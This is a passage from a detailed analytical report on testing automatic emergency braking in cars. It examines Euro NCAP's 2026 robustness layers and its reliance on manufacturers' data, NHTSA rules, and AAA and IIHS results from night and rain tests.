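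Some cells, including every head-on collision, are too dangerous or too fast for the equipment. The manufacturer must supply simulations or data from its own track tests for a random selection of those. Euro NCAP may still test any of them physically.

The laboratories also check some of the robustness layers. Five of these concern the car's decisions and control. In one, a human driver takes over from the steering robot shortly before the expected impact. The others slightly change the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading. Euro NCAP picks one at random for each scenario and adds it to the verification tests. If the result is worse than the predicted colour, the layer fails and the laboratory repeats the test without it. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as cyclists, fails in all scenarios with that kind of road user.

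Because a manufacturer can't know which cells or layers Euro NCAP will choose, it gains little by tuning a car to a few of them. But the weather is the same in every test. Euro NCAP's protocol requires a dry track, no rain or snow, visibility above 1 km and a plain background. Daylight tests require more than 2,000 lux, and the car must not drive towards or away from direct sun. Four of the pedestrian scenarios also have a night version that laboratories check routinely. Apart from those night tests, a manufacturer could tune a system to dry, clear, uncluttered days, and no random choice of cells would reveal it.

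### Where the track checks stop

Eight more robustness layers concern perception. Half of them deal with weather, darkness or glare:

| Condition | What the manufacturer must show | Track test |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | The function remains available | None |
| Low sun | The function remains available | None |
| Darkness (1 lux) in scenarios normally run by day | A result better than red | Only if Euro NCAP requests it |
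| Headlamp glare from a stationary car in the next lane | A result better than red | Only if Euro NCAP requests it |

Euro NCAP counts a function as available if it can detect and classify objects, even with some loss of performance. This standard is low, because a system that detects pedestrians in fog too late for the car to stop still counts as available. The standard for darkness is clearer but also fairly low. A car that approaches a stationary one at 60 km/h in the dark could hit it at 30 km/h and still meet the layer's standard.

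These layers also add little to the score. The layers that apply to a scenario share 10% of its points equally, so if eight apply, each is worth 1.25%. Rain, fog and dirt together count as one layer. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good rating by doing well in the basic tests. They expect later versions of the scheme to give robustness more weight.

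The published percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a car would perform in fog or other bad weather. In the ratings that ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reported in November, the Mercedes-Benz GLE scored 87% for crash avoidance and the Nissan Leaf 58%, partly because front corner radars aren't standard on the Leaf. The scheme evidently separates stronger systems from weaker ones, but robustness layers can account for only about ten points of that 29-point gap, and weather for perhaps one.

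### The field data template

To claim a perception layer, the manufacturer fills in form CA 003, the current version of which is Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026). The manufacturer first lists each sensor, its position and any protection against the weather, such as a heating panel. It then ticks a box for every combination of condition and road user in which it claims the system works, and describes how it validated those claims. The evidence can come from recordings used to train the software, long-term studies of a few instrumented cars, campaigns with test drivers, customers' cars or a test track.

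In the next part, the manufacturer describes the dataset by entering the distance driven and the percentages on urban, interurban and motorway roads, by day and by night, under clear and cloudy skies, and on dry, wet and snowy surfaces. There is no field for fog, falling rain or low sun.

Manufacturers also report three performance figures on the form. The detection rate is the percentage of relevant objects that the system correctly identified, and classification accuracy measures how precisely it identified them. The false-positive rate covers emergency braking for objects that don't exist or aren't in the car's path. Manufacturers enter these figures separately for each source of data but not for each condition, so a detection rate of 98% could come almost entirely from clear days and hide a sharp drop in fog. The form includes a column for results on the training recordings, where a detector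 should do unusually well because it has learned from them. It doesn't specify how to establish which objects were actually present, or whether to count false braking per kilometre, per hour or in some other way.

For each combination of condition and road user, the manufacturer must also supply at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, of the system classifying objects. Since rain, fog and dirt share one entry, the evidence for pedestrians in bad weather could amount to nine seconds of video, all of it in drizzle. Because the manufacturer chooses the clips, they can show that a system is able to detect a pedestrian in the rain, but not how often it fails to.

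More usefully, the manufacturer must declare with the clips that the car's strategy for avoiding collisions is the same in these conditions as in the track tests. This should rule out software that recognises a pedestrian in the rain but brakes less firmly than it would on a dry track.

Euro NCAP has loosened the form since first issuing it. The introduction to its *Field Data Template* (2025) stated only that manufacturers should have real-world evidence and that the function must never become fully unavailable. The July 2026 revision lets manufacturers offer other kinds of evidence and leave fields blank if the information is unavailable, not applicable or commercially sensitive. In it, Euro NCAP says it intends to judge whether each manufacturer has made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to validate its system, not to compare their figures or hold them to a set standard. The revision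 is stricter in requiring manufacturers to justify any loss of performance with evidence.

An assessor could still learn something valuable from a careful submission, for example that the manufacturer had driven widely in snow, found that ice blocked the radar and fitted a heater. But the assessor would be reviewing how the company developed the system, and would not get a miss rate in fog that could be compared across cars.

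### Why Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers

Palao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on manufacturers' evidence means the programme is "not fully independent for these aspects of the assessment". They call this reliance a transitional measure and say that work is under way to reduce it.

Their main reason is repeatability. A rating scheme has to treat every car alike, and Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025 at several laboratories. If one car is tested in thick fog and the next in thin fog, the difference in their scores may come from the fog. The other reason is the amount of testing. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) puts the number of driver-assistance test variations at more than 1,200, up from about 600 under the previous rules, and describes track time as the main bottleneck. AB Dynamics sells test equipment, so it benefits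 from this claim, but doubling the number of test variations would strain any proving ground.

These reasons are convincing for natural fog and a low sun, which laboratories cannot produce on demand. They are weaker for darkness and headlamp glare, where the obstacle is mostly time and money. Any laboratory can wait for nightfall and park a car with its headlamps on in the next lane, and Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) already contains instructions for a glare test.

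The gap matters because the unchecked conditions may be the most damaging. Perez and colleagues tested a camera and a radar under the new layers but left out weather because Euro NCAP judges it on field data. They expect, based on earlier research, that the layers that rely on field data have a significant effect on perception.

### Tuning to the test

Euro NCAP introduced the robustness layers partly because it suspected that some manufacturers were optimising for its tests at the expense of real-world driving. Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, explained the suspicion in an interview for Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*. He said that small changes, such as moving the car slightly to one side or placing another vehicle next to the target, had a "tremendous effect" on performance. He added that other manufacturers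 took a thorough approach, and named no company in either group.

In exploratory track tests, Euro NCAP found that some cars with high baseline scores responded much less well after changes as minor as adding traffic cones beside the road. This is consistent with deliberate tuning to the tests but doesn't prove it. Engineers who spend years developing a system against the same dummies on the same plain tracks may end up with one that works best there, much as a neural network can overfit its training data. The effect on pedestrians is the same whether or not the tuning was deliberate, but if it wasn't, a manufacturer could sincerely believe its own predictions and still be wrong about ordinary streets.

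A published case in which an official check contradicted a manufacturer's prediction would be stronger evidence, but there appears to be none that names the car. The cars in the exploratory tests are anonymous, and Palao and colleagues compared each car with its own baseline results, not with its maker's forecasts. Verification tests under the 2026 rules must sometimes fail, or the elaborate penalties would be unnecessary, but a failed test only lowers a percentage score. Nobody can tell from a score of 70% alone whether the manufacturer predicted 70% or predicted more and lost points after a failed test. The lack of published contradictions is therefore little reason to trust the predictions.

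### American ratings

NHTSA runs a similar consumer programme in the United States, the New Car Assessment Program. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added four driver-assistance features to the programme, starting with 2026 models. According to TimesLIVE's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026), NHTSA later postponed the change by one model year after carmakers asked for more time.

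One 2026 model, the Tesla Model Y, has nevertheless passed. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* reported in May 2026 that Model Ys built since 12 November 2025 had met the criteria for all four features, including pedestrian AEB. NHTSA did not say who ran the tests, but according to Auto123's *Tesla Model Y first model to pass new NHTSA safety tests*, Tesla ran them and the agency reviewed and confirmed the data. NHTSA plans to begin its own tests of the new features with 2027 models.

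If Auto123 is right, the pass is a vendor benchmark, though a better one than most because the regulator chose the tests and the pass mark. Reviewing the results could reveal a mistake in the analysis or a run that broke the rules, but would be much less likely to reveal a failed run that the manufacturer had left out. Euro NCAP's random tests are a stronger safeguard, even at three per scenario, because an outside laboratory sees every attempt.

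The announcement came while NHTSA was investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs when poor visibility impairs its cameras, a contrast The Next Web (2026) noted at the time. The test results don't contradict the investigation, because the tests covered standard safety features and Full Self-Driving is separate, more ambitious software. But a buyer who reads that a Tesla passed a pedestrian test could easily assume that the result also applies to Full Self-Driving.

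The United States also relies on manufacturers to certify that their own cars meet the legal minimum. AEB was due to become mandatory on new light vehicles in September 2029, but Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has delayed the requirement until September 2031, and until 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA explained that although almost all new light vehicles already have AEB as standard, it was unsure whether they could meet the performance requirements in time.

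### The case for fleet data

A good argument for manufacturers using their own data is that no outside tester can drive nearly as far. Suppose a million cars share a perception system and each drives 12,000 km a year, half a percent of it in fog. Together they drive 60 million km in fog each year. A test team with ten cars, each driving 500 km in fog every day, would need more than 30 years to match that. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path once in every million km of fog, the fleet encounters 60 such cases a year, while the test team may wait months for one.

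Fleets are also the best source of evidence on false braking. A car that brakes hard for no reason once in 100,000 km would probably show no fault in track tests, but a large fleet would record the fault many times a day. Euro NCAP accepts that track tests can miss such faults. If a system cuts the car's speed by more than 35 km/h in a test, the manufacturer must submit a dossier showing that the system rarely brakes without cause on real roads. Euro NCAP may check this with tests in which the car should not brake.

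Re-simulation lets engineers test new software on rare events that a car has already recorded. If a car stores its sensor signals from a near miss with a cyclist in heavy rain, for example, engineers can later run a new version of the software on them to see whether it would have detected the cyclist sooner. They can repeat this with every update and across thousands of stored events. An independent track test covers only the version installed on the day, and a road trial cannot repeat the same event in the same conditions.

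Fleet data is a poor record of missed detections. A system that brakes when the road is clear records the braking, but one that fails to detect a pedestrian may record nothing. A crash or a hard stop by the driver may trigger the car to save the event, but a driver who sees the pedestrian early and slows gently won't trigger it. In the worst fog, the system may log very few pedestrians because it can't detect them. Instrumented cars with additional sensors can record some of what the system missed, but they drive far fewer miles.

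Another limitation is that data from customers' cars becomes available only once the model, or another with the same system, is on sale, so owners drive in fog before engineers see the results. And when re-simulation shows an earlier detection, engineers still have to calculate or simulate whether the car would have stopped.

None of this justifies letting the manufacturer choose which clips an assessor sees. Euro NCAP could use random selection, as it already does on the track. It would name a random set of dates, places and weather conditions and ask for every matching recording of an encounter with a pedestrian. The manufacturer would still supply the recordings, and pedestrians its system never logged would still be missing, but the manufacturer would find it much harder to leave out recorded failures.

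## Track tests at night and under headlamp glare

Darkness is easier for independent testers to study on a closed track than any other condition that impairs a camera. American testers found cars that braked reliably for a pedestrian dummy by day but often hit it at night.

### AAA's test of four cars

In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four saloon cars towards an adult dummy at night. All four hit it at full speed in every run. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a repeat of that test with newer versions of the same models: a 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3.

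The researchers tested the cars on dry asphalt at an airfield in Shafter, California. A test driver held the car at 40 km/h while a low robotic platform carried the dummy across its path at 5 km/h. The dummy was 180 cm tall, with moving limbs, and started 4 m from the centre of the car's path. If the car kept its speed and course, the middle of its bumper would hit the dummy. When the car sounded a warning, the driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second but did not brake or steer. At night the cars used low-beam headlamps, and the track had no street lighting.

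A satellite-guided unit in each car recorded its movement and its distance from the dummy 100 times a second. A microphone picked up the warning, a sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the driver hadn't touched it, and a camera on the roof filmed any impact. The researchers repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or its position by more than 30 cm. Dealers had aligned the wheels and calibrated the sensors beforehand, except on the Tesla, whose maker said its sensors needed no calibration, so the cars were probably in better condition than many on the road.

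Both by day and at night, each car made five valid runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing and then five with it in a high-visibility shirt and trousers. The high-visibility outfit combined fluorescent fabric with reflective material and met the American Class 3 standard for road workers. The table gives the number of runs in which each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
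|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 night runs (60%), up from 0 of 16 in 2019, but the Camry and the Model 3 accounted for nine of the 12 successes. The Accord and the Malibu avoided the dummy in every daytime run but hit it in most of their night runs.

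### How late the cars reacted

The distances at which the cars responded are more informative than the number of collisions. They are averages for the dummy in ordinary clothing, calculated from AAA's run-by-run results, excluding runs in which the car did not respond.

| Car | Warning by day | Warning at night | Braking by day | Braking at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 22.0 m | 22.3 m | 12.3 m | 13.0 m |
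| Tesla Model 3 | 25.2 m | 25.5 m | Never braked | 3.2 m |
| Honda Accord | 18.0 m | 9.5 m | 11.4 m | 8.2 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 18.5 m | 10.8 m | 10.4 m | 7.9 m |

Darkness made almost no difference to when the Camry reacted. The Accord's warning came 8.5 m later at night than by day, which is about three-quarters of a second at 40 km/h, and the car gave no warning in two of the five runs. Since the car, speed and dummy were the same, the delay probably comes from detection, although the software may also require more certainty in the dark before it acts.

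A car that brakes at 1 g, about the limit on dry asphalt, needs 6.3 m to stop from 40 km/h, plus the distance it travels while brake pressure builds. In one night run the Accord started braking 5.9 m from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. It avoided the dummy in the two runs where it started braking 8.9 and 9.9 m away.

Late detection does not explain every failure. In two night runs, the Malibu began braking at nearly the same distance from the dummy, 8.8 and 8.9 m. In one run it braked at up to 1.03 g and stopped 1.2 m short, while in the other it never exceeded 0.69 g and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. The system had detected something both times, so the difference may lie in its detection confidence or in how the control software responded, but measurements from outside the car can't distinguish between the two.

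The Model 3's results show how a count of avoided collisions can mislead. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the car warned the driver in every run but never applied the brakes. It slowed, at 0.2 g, only because its electric motor recovers energy when the driver lifts off the accelerator. At that rate it needs more than 30 m to stop, and the warnings came 24 to 27 m from the dummy. In the three runs that count as successes, the dummy must have walked clear, with 14 to 22 cm to spare. The car hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. AAA suggests that the brakes did not engage because slowing with the motor was enough, but this can't explain the two collisions.

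At night the Model 3 braked in all five runs, at an average distance of 3.2 m. It could stop in that distance because the driver had already lifted off the accelerator, which cut the speed to about 30 km/h. The test therefore measured the car together with a quick, compliant driver. It doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had kept a foot on the accelerator.

### High-visibility clothing at night

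High-visibility clothing had no clear effect overall, since the four cars avoided the dummy in 13 night runs with it and 12 without it. But the effect seemed to differ greatly between cars. With the clothing, the Malibu's successes rose from one to three, while the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs.

Five runs with each outfit are too few to prove that the clothing caused the Accord's failure. At night, the car responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The evidence that darkness matters is much stronger. With the dummy in the same high-visibility outfit, the Accord responded in all five runs by day and in none at night, which would happen by chance once in 252 times.

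A plausible physical explanation is that reflective strips send headlamp light back towards the car, so a camera may record a few very bright bands on a dark shape instead of the outline of a person. AAA didn't test this explanation. In a January 2025 study that AAA cites, the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body for American insurers, reported that certain systems were less likely to recognise pedestrians in high-visibility clothing. The two sets of results support each other, although the Institute's study did not specifically cover the Class 3 outfits AAA used.

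### The insurers' night ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the data institute's sister organisation, had started rating cars on night tests three years earlier. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) gave results for 23 midsize cars, midsize SUVs and small pickups. Four earned the top rating of superior, seven were rated advanced, eight were rated basic and four earned no credit. In the daylight test, 19 of the 23 had been rated superior or advanced.

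In one night scenario, an adult dummy crossed the road as the car approached at about 20 or 40 km/h. In the other, the dummy moved along the edge of the lane as the car approached from behind at 40 or 60 km/h. Ambient light had to stay below 1 lux. Each car made five runs per test on dry pavement with its low beams and five with its high beams, and its score depended on its average speed reduction. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed and with both beams.

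With high beams, most of the advanced-rated cars avoided the crossing dummy at both speeds and the roadside dummy at 40 km/h, but most of them struggled in the same tests with low beams. For cars that rely on a camera, IIHS therefore limited the rating to vehicles with the headlamps it had tested. A trim level with different headlamps may detect pedestrians differently in the dark, even if the camera and software are identical.

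Three of the 23 vehicles, all Volkswagens, used radar alone. IIHS calculated their night ratings from their daylight results, which is reasonable because radar does not depend on light. Those results were mediocre, so all three were rated only basic.

IIHS and AAA both tested the Camry, Accord and Malibu, and their results put the three models in the same order. IIHS rated the 2022 Camry superior and the Accord advanced, and gave the Malibu no credit. In AAA's later test, the Camry avoided a dummy in ordinary clothing in five night runs, the Accord in two and the Malibu in one. Three models is a small sample, and the cars were from different model years, but the agreement suggests these tests measure real differences between manufacturers' systems.

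IIHS (2025) lists the separate night rating as running from 2022 to 2023. Since 2024, a combined pedestrian rating has covered both day and night. For 2026, a car needs a good combined rating to win Top Safety Pick+, the institute's higher award, and at least an acceptable one to win the basic award. eDriving's *IIHS pushes improvements in crash avoidance with 2026 awards* reports 63 winners at the start of the award season, 45 of them at the higher level. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the Audi A6, BMW X1, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Crosstrek Hybrid also earned the higher award in July.

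These awards give manufacturers a reason to improve at night, which may help explain the progress AAA measured. But a buyer can't tell from an award alone how a car performs in the dark, and an award doesn't guarantee success in another organisation's test. IIHS reported that the Tesla Model 3 won the lower award in 2025, when it required at least an acceptable pedestrian rating. In the same year, AAA published the daytime runs in which a Model 3 never applied its brakes.

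### Night under street lamps

Night tests differ in how dark they are. Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) requires a row of street lamps, 25 m apart and 5 m high, for night tests with crossing pedestrians. The light along the car's path must average about 19 lux when the pedestrian crosses from the near side and about 25 lux when the pedestrian crosses from the far side. No point on the pedestrian's path may have less than 5 lux. The background must be below 1 lux, as in the IIHS test, but Euro NCAP's laboratories measure it with the lamps off.

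Euro NCAP based these values on German crash data for main roads in towns, where street lighting is normal. They are a fair choice for a city, but a camera can detect a crossing pedestrian much more easily there than on an unlit road, where the headlamps supply nearly all the light. The darkness layer, which uses 1 lux, applies only to scenarios that otherwise run by day. An adult crossing an unlit road, the case in which the Accord and the Malibu failed, therefore appears to fall outside both the routine night tests and the darkness layer.

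### Small changes to a simple test

Before settling its 2026 rules, Euro NCAP investigated how much small changes to a scenario affect the result. Palao and colleagues list about 20 variations that its laboratories tried on four unnamed cars. In one set of tests, an adult dummy crossed from the far side of the road. The laboratories added a speed bump, a parked car or a line of cones, dressed the dummy in a dark dress or a high-visibility jacket, kept its legs still, or put a second pedestrian beside it. In another set, the test car approached a stationary car turned 45, 135 or 180 degrees. The laboratories also made the test car weave slightly, by about 20 or 40 cm in the pedestrian tests.

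Testers graded each variation by how many of a car's runs it affected, from none to all. Most systems remained stable under moderate changes and began to fail when they had less time to react. A minor change could badly affect one car and have no effect on another.

Palao and colleagues report that changes in how the target moved, such as its speed, heading or starting position, hurt performance more often than changes meant to challenge perception. They publish little evidence for this ranking. The variations they list for the four cars include no change to the target's speed or starting position. For details they refer readers to *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, which analyses crash and traffic data and leaves its project's track tests of three systems to a separate report. None of the variations listed for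 the four cars changed the lighting either, so the ranking cannot show that darkness matters less than motion. Palao and colleagues consider it too early to draw strong conclusions about which kind of change matters more.

A change in the pedestrian's motion can also make perception harder by giving the sensors less time. In AAA's test, the dummy took about 3.6 seconds from its first movement to reach the middle of the car's path, assuming steady acceleration over the first metre. In one Euro NCAP variation, the pedestrian moves at 8 km/h instead of 5, which reduces this to about 2.5 seconds. In another, the dummy starts 3 m away instead of 4, which reduces it to about 2.9 seconds. If a camera takes an extra three-quarters of a second to detect a pedestrian in the dark, as the Accord's late warnings suggest, a faster pedestrian leaves even less time for the car to respond. Combining the two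 changes would be a more demanding test than either alone, but Euro NCAP currently adds only one layer at a time.

### Measuring the sensors directly

Perez and colleagues, most of whom work for the Spanish testing company IDIADA, drove towards target cars under several of Euro NCAP's robustness layers. To assess the sensors separately from the braking software, they recorded the output of their camera and radar and ignored whether the car braked.

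The researchers discarded detections too far from the target's true position to belong to it. They then calculated the share of instants in which the sensor had detected the target within each 10 m interval of distance. The resulting curve of detection against distance shows whether darkness makes a sensor miss objects at all distances or only when they are far away.

Darkness impaired the camera more than any other layer tested, but had no significant effect on the radar. When the target car's heading changed, the camera detected it less often at 100 to 150 m and gave inaccurate distances at closer range. Euro NCAP classes heading as a test of decisions and control, so this result is further evidence that changes in motion are hard to separate from changes in perception.

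The researchers conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating their control software, without fitting more accurate sensors. This may be true of the small changes in speed and heading, but it's hard to reconcile with the camera's results in the dark. Software can combine the camera with a radar that still detects the target, but it can't recover an object that neither sensor detected. The targets were cars, which reflect radar strongly, so the radar may not perform as steadily with pedestrians. In the crossing tests between cars, usually neither sensor detected the target early enough for the researchers to judge the effect of a layer.

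### The headlamp-glare test

The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's bulletin CA 002 describes two headlamp glare tests, both with a pedestrian dummy crossing at night under street lamps. A stationary car with its low beams on faces the tested car from the middle of the next lane. The stationary car's front is 1.5 to 2.5 m beyond the dummy's path, and its centre is 1.75 m from the marking between the lanes.

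In the first test, the dummy starts on the far side, 6 m from the point of impact, and would be hit by the middle of the bumper. It first walks through the beams of the stationary car, so the tested car's camera has to detect a dark figure close to two bright lamps. In the second test, the dummy starts on the near side, 4 m from the middle of the tested car's path, and would be hit a quarter of the way across the bumper. It never passes in front of the stationary car, whose lamps shine from beyond the dummy and to one side. The far-side test looks harder for a camera, although its street lighting is slightly brighter.

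The bulletin specifies the stationary car's position but not how much light should reach the tested car's windscreen. Lamps differ in height, brightness and aim, so two laboratories could follow the instructions exactly and produce different amounts of glare. A light meter at the camera's position would solve this at little cost. Keeping the lamps stationary makes the test repeatable but leaves out how glare from a moving oncoming car grows and shifts across the image over a few seconds.

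There is little evidence on how much headlamp glare matters in practice. IIHS reported in October 2025 that glare plays a part in only a tiny fraction of night crashes, and that this share has hardly changed over the past decade. That is mildly reassuring about human drivers, but it is weak evidence about cameras, because they saturate and flare differently from the eye and because investigators who record glare are usually asking what the driver saw.

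### What a dummy on a dry track can stand for

The crossing scenario is sensible to test. Petersson and colleagues found that crashes in which the car and pedestrian travel straight on crossing paths make up 52% to 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes in their German and Swedish data, and 63% to 82% of the fatal ones. AAA's test speed of 40 km/h is close to the average speeds in German reconstructions, where cars were travelling at 37 km/h two seconds before impact if the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h if from the left.

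But many drivers were going much faster than the average, and braking distance rises with the square of speed. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 1 g needs about 14 m to stop. If the Malibu started braking at the same 7.9 m as in AAA's night runs, it would still hit the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. A good result at 40 km/h therefore doesn't ensure a good result on faster roads, which are often unlit.

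The use of dummies also limits these tests. Perez and colleagues left their targets' appearance unchanged because sensors might not recognise an altered dummy. AAA's high-visibility outfit raises the same concern, but it evidently didn't make the dummy unrecognisable in general, since the other three cars braked for the dressed dummy at night and the Accord did so by day. A test with one adult dummy of average male size also doesn't show how a system would respond to a child, a wheelchair user or someone bent over a pushchair.

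AAA chose its cars to match its 2019 study, so they are not a representative sample of the market, and it tested only one car of each model. The Accord had more than 31,000 miles on it, while the others each had fewer than 6,000. AAA checked and calibrated the Accord before the test, but it could still have had a fault that other Accords don't. With only five runs per condition, each car's success rate also has a wide margin of error.

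All these night tests took place on dry surfaces. Rain on the windscreen and reflections from a wet road would make the same scenarios harder. Cars are therefore unlikely to do better in the rain than they did in these tests, and a car that avoided the dummy may still hit it there. AAA has studied rain separately. The tests also had a dummy in the car's path every time, so they could not show whether a system that brakes early in the dark also brakes for shadows.

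### The American rule on braking in the dark

IIHS president David Harkey told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute asked NHTSA to require pedestrian braking in the dark after its own research found that systems worked poorly there. NHTSA included the requirement in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, issued in 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that new light vehicles must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. They must brake automatically for a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and for a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h). The standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead only at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), so above that they must brake but need not stop in time.

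When NHTSA announced the standard, it described the technology as "mature enough to require" in all new cars and light trucks. On 24 November 2026 it proposed the two-year delay. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The original deadlines, September 2029 for large manufacturers and September 2030 for small ones, stand unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, though some trade reports, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line's coverage, treat the delay as settled.

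NHTSA is concerned that models that manufacturers can't certify in time would be illegal to sell. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. AAA's results offer some support to each side. The Camry avoided the dummy in all ten of its night runs, so a mass-market car can already do this at 40 km/h on a dry track. But the standard covers much higher speeds, at which the same detection distance would be too short, and two of AAA's four cars could not reliably avoid the dummy even at 40 km/h.

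## Trials in rain, fog, snow and low sun

The night tests all took place on dry tracks in clear air. To learn how rain or fog affects the same cars, testers must either create those conditions artificially or wait for them to occur. Artificial weather is repeatable but may not resemble natural weather, which seldom stays steady long enough to compare two cars.

### AAA's rain test of 2021

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) describes a rain system that researchers built to travel with the car while they tested its advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). A tank and a high-pressure pump in the boot fed a nozzle that sprayed one litre of water a minute over the whole windscreen, while the wipers ran at medium speed. The road stayed dry, and the researchers left the radar unsprayed, partly because they expected rain to have little effect on it. The test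 therefore isolated one effect of rain, water on the glass in front of the camera.

A car at 35 mph would collect a litre of water a minute on its windscreen in rain of roughly 20 mm an hour, which most forecasters would call heavy. This estimate assumes that the windscreen covers about 1 m² seen from above and 0.7 m² seen from the front, and that raindrops fall at 6 m/s. AAA, however, described the conditions as moderate and warned that drivers could meet worse.

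The researchers tested four 2020 model-year crossovers on closed roads at a speedway in Fontana, California. For the braking test, each car approached a stationary dummy car at 25 mph (40 km/h) or 35 mph (56 km/h), and the driver did nothing to avoid it. AAA left the Volkswagen Tiguan out of the braking results after discovering that its automatic braking uses only radar. The table shows how many runs ended with each of the other three hitting the dummy.

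| Car | Speed | Clean and dry | Sprayed | Dirty windscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Buick Enclave | 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

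AAA reported collisions in 17% of sprayed runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The 25 mph figure should be 20%, because the researchers stopped after two runs with the RAV4 to avoid damaging it, leaving ten runs instead of twelve. The 35 mph figure means little without its dry baseline, since cars also hit the target in 17% of dry runs at that speed. AAA's press release, which Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021) carried, left that baseline out. Even if the spray had no effect, four or more of the six collisions at 35 mph would fall among the sprayed runs about a third of the time.

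The evidence is stronger when each car is considered separately. The RAV4 hit the target in five of its six sprayed runs and in none of its eight dry ones. If the spray made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the sprayed runs about once in 330 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the RAV4 being singled out as the worst of three cars. The Enclave and the Santa Fe did no worse with the spray than without it.

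Oddly, the RAV4's warnings came no later in the spray. In its worst run at 35 mph, it warned the driver 40 m from the target and began braking at 23 m, both about the same as in the dry, yet it hit the target at 22 mph. It must have braked at only about 0.3 g on average, when it needed a little over 0.5 g to stop in time. Perhaps the radar, which wasn't sprayed, triggered the warning and the first gentle braking, and the software delayed hard braking until the camera confirmed the target. AAA couldn't check this because it took its measurements from outside the system. If the researchers had recorded only the distance of the first warning, they would have found no effect of rain on any of the three cars.

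The RAV4 also stopped only 10 to 23 cm short of the target in the dry at 35 mph, so a slight loss of braking was enough to cause a collision. In two of its three collisions in tests at that speed, it had slowed to 4 mph or less by impact. The third impact was at 22 mph, but all three count equally in a tally of collisions.

In the lane-keeping test, the cars drove at 45 mph (72 km/h) with the driver touching the wheel only lightly. In the spray, they crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs, or 69%. The Tiguan left its lane in all four of its runs. AAA gives no matching count for the dry runs, but the RAV4 left its lane in one of them, so 69% overstates the effect of the water by an unknown amount. Water should still affect steering more than braking, because radar can't detect painted lines and so can't replace a camera whose view of them is obscured by water.

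The researchers also stamped a mixture of dirt and insects onto the windscreen in a 15 cm square around the camera. None of the 24 braking runs ended in a collision, and lane keeping changed little. The Enclave did better with a dirty windscreen than with a clean one, which suggests that results from four runs can vary a lot by chance. AAA did not try a denser pattern, so the result applies only to light dirt.

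These were 2020 models, so their collision rates shouldn't be applied to cars on sale now. AAA's night tests showed clear progress between 2019 and 2025, but performance in rain may have improved as much or hardly at all.

### Fog and rain chambers

AAA's method wets only the glass, whereas a weather chamber, usually a long enclosed hall or tunnel, also fills the air with fog or rain. To make fog, high-pressure nozzles break water into droplets small enough to stay suspended. Operators can start with thicker fog than they need and let it thin out, or hold it steady by adding more in short bursts. An instrument measures the visibility V by how much the fog weakens a light beam. For rain, nozzles in the ceiling release larger drops, and gauges record the rate in millimetres per hour.

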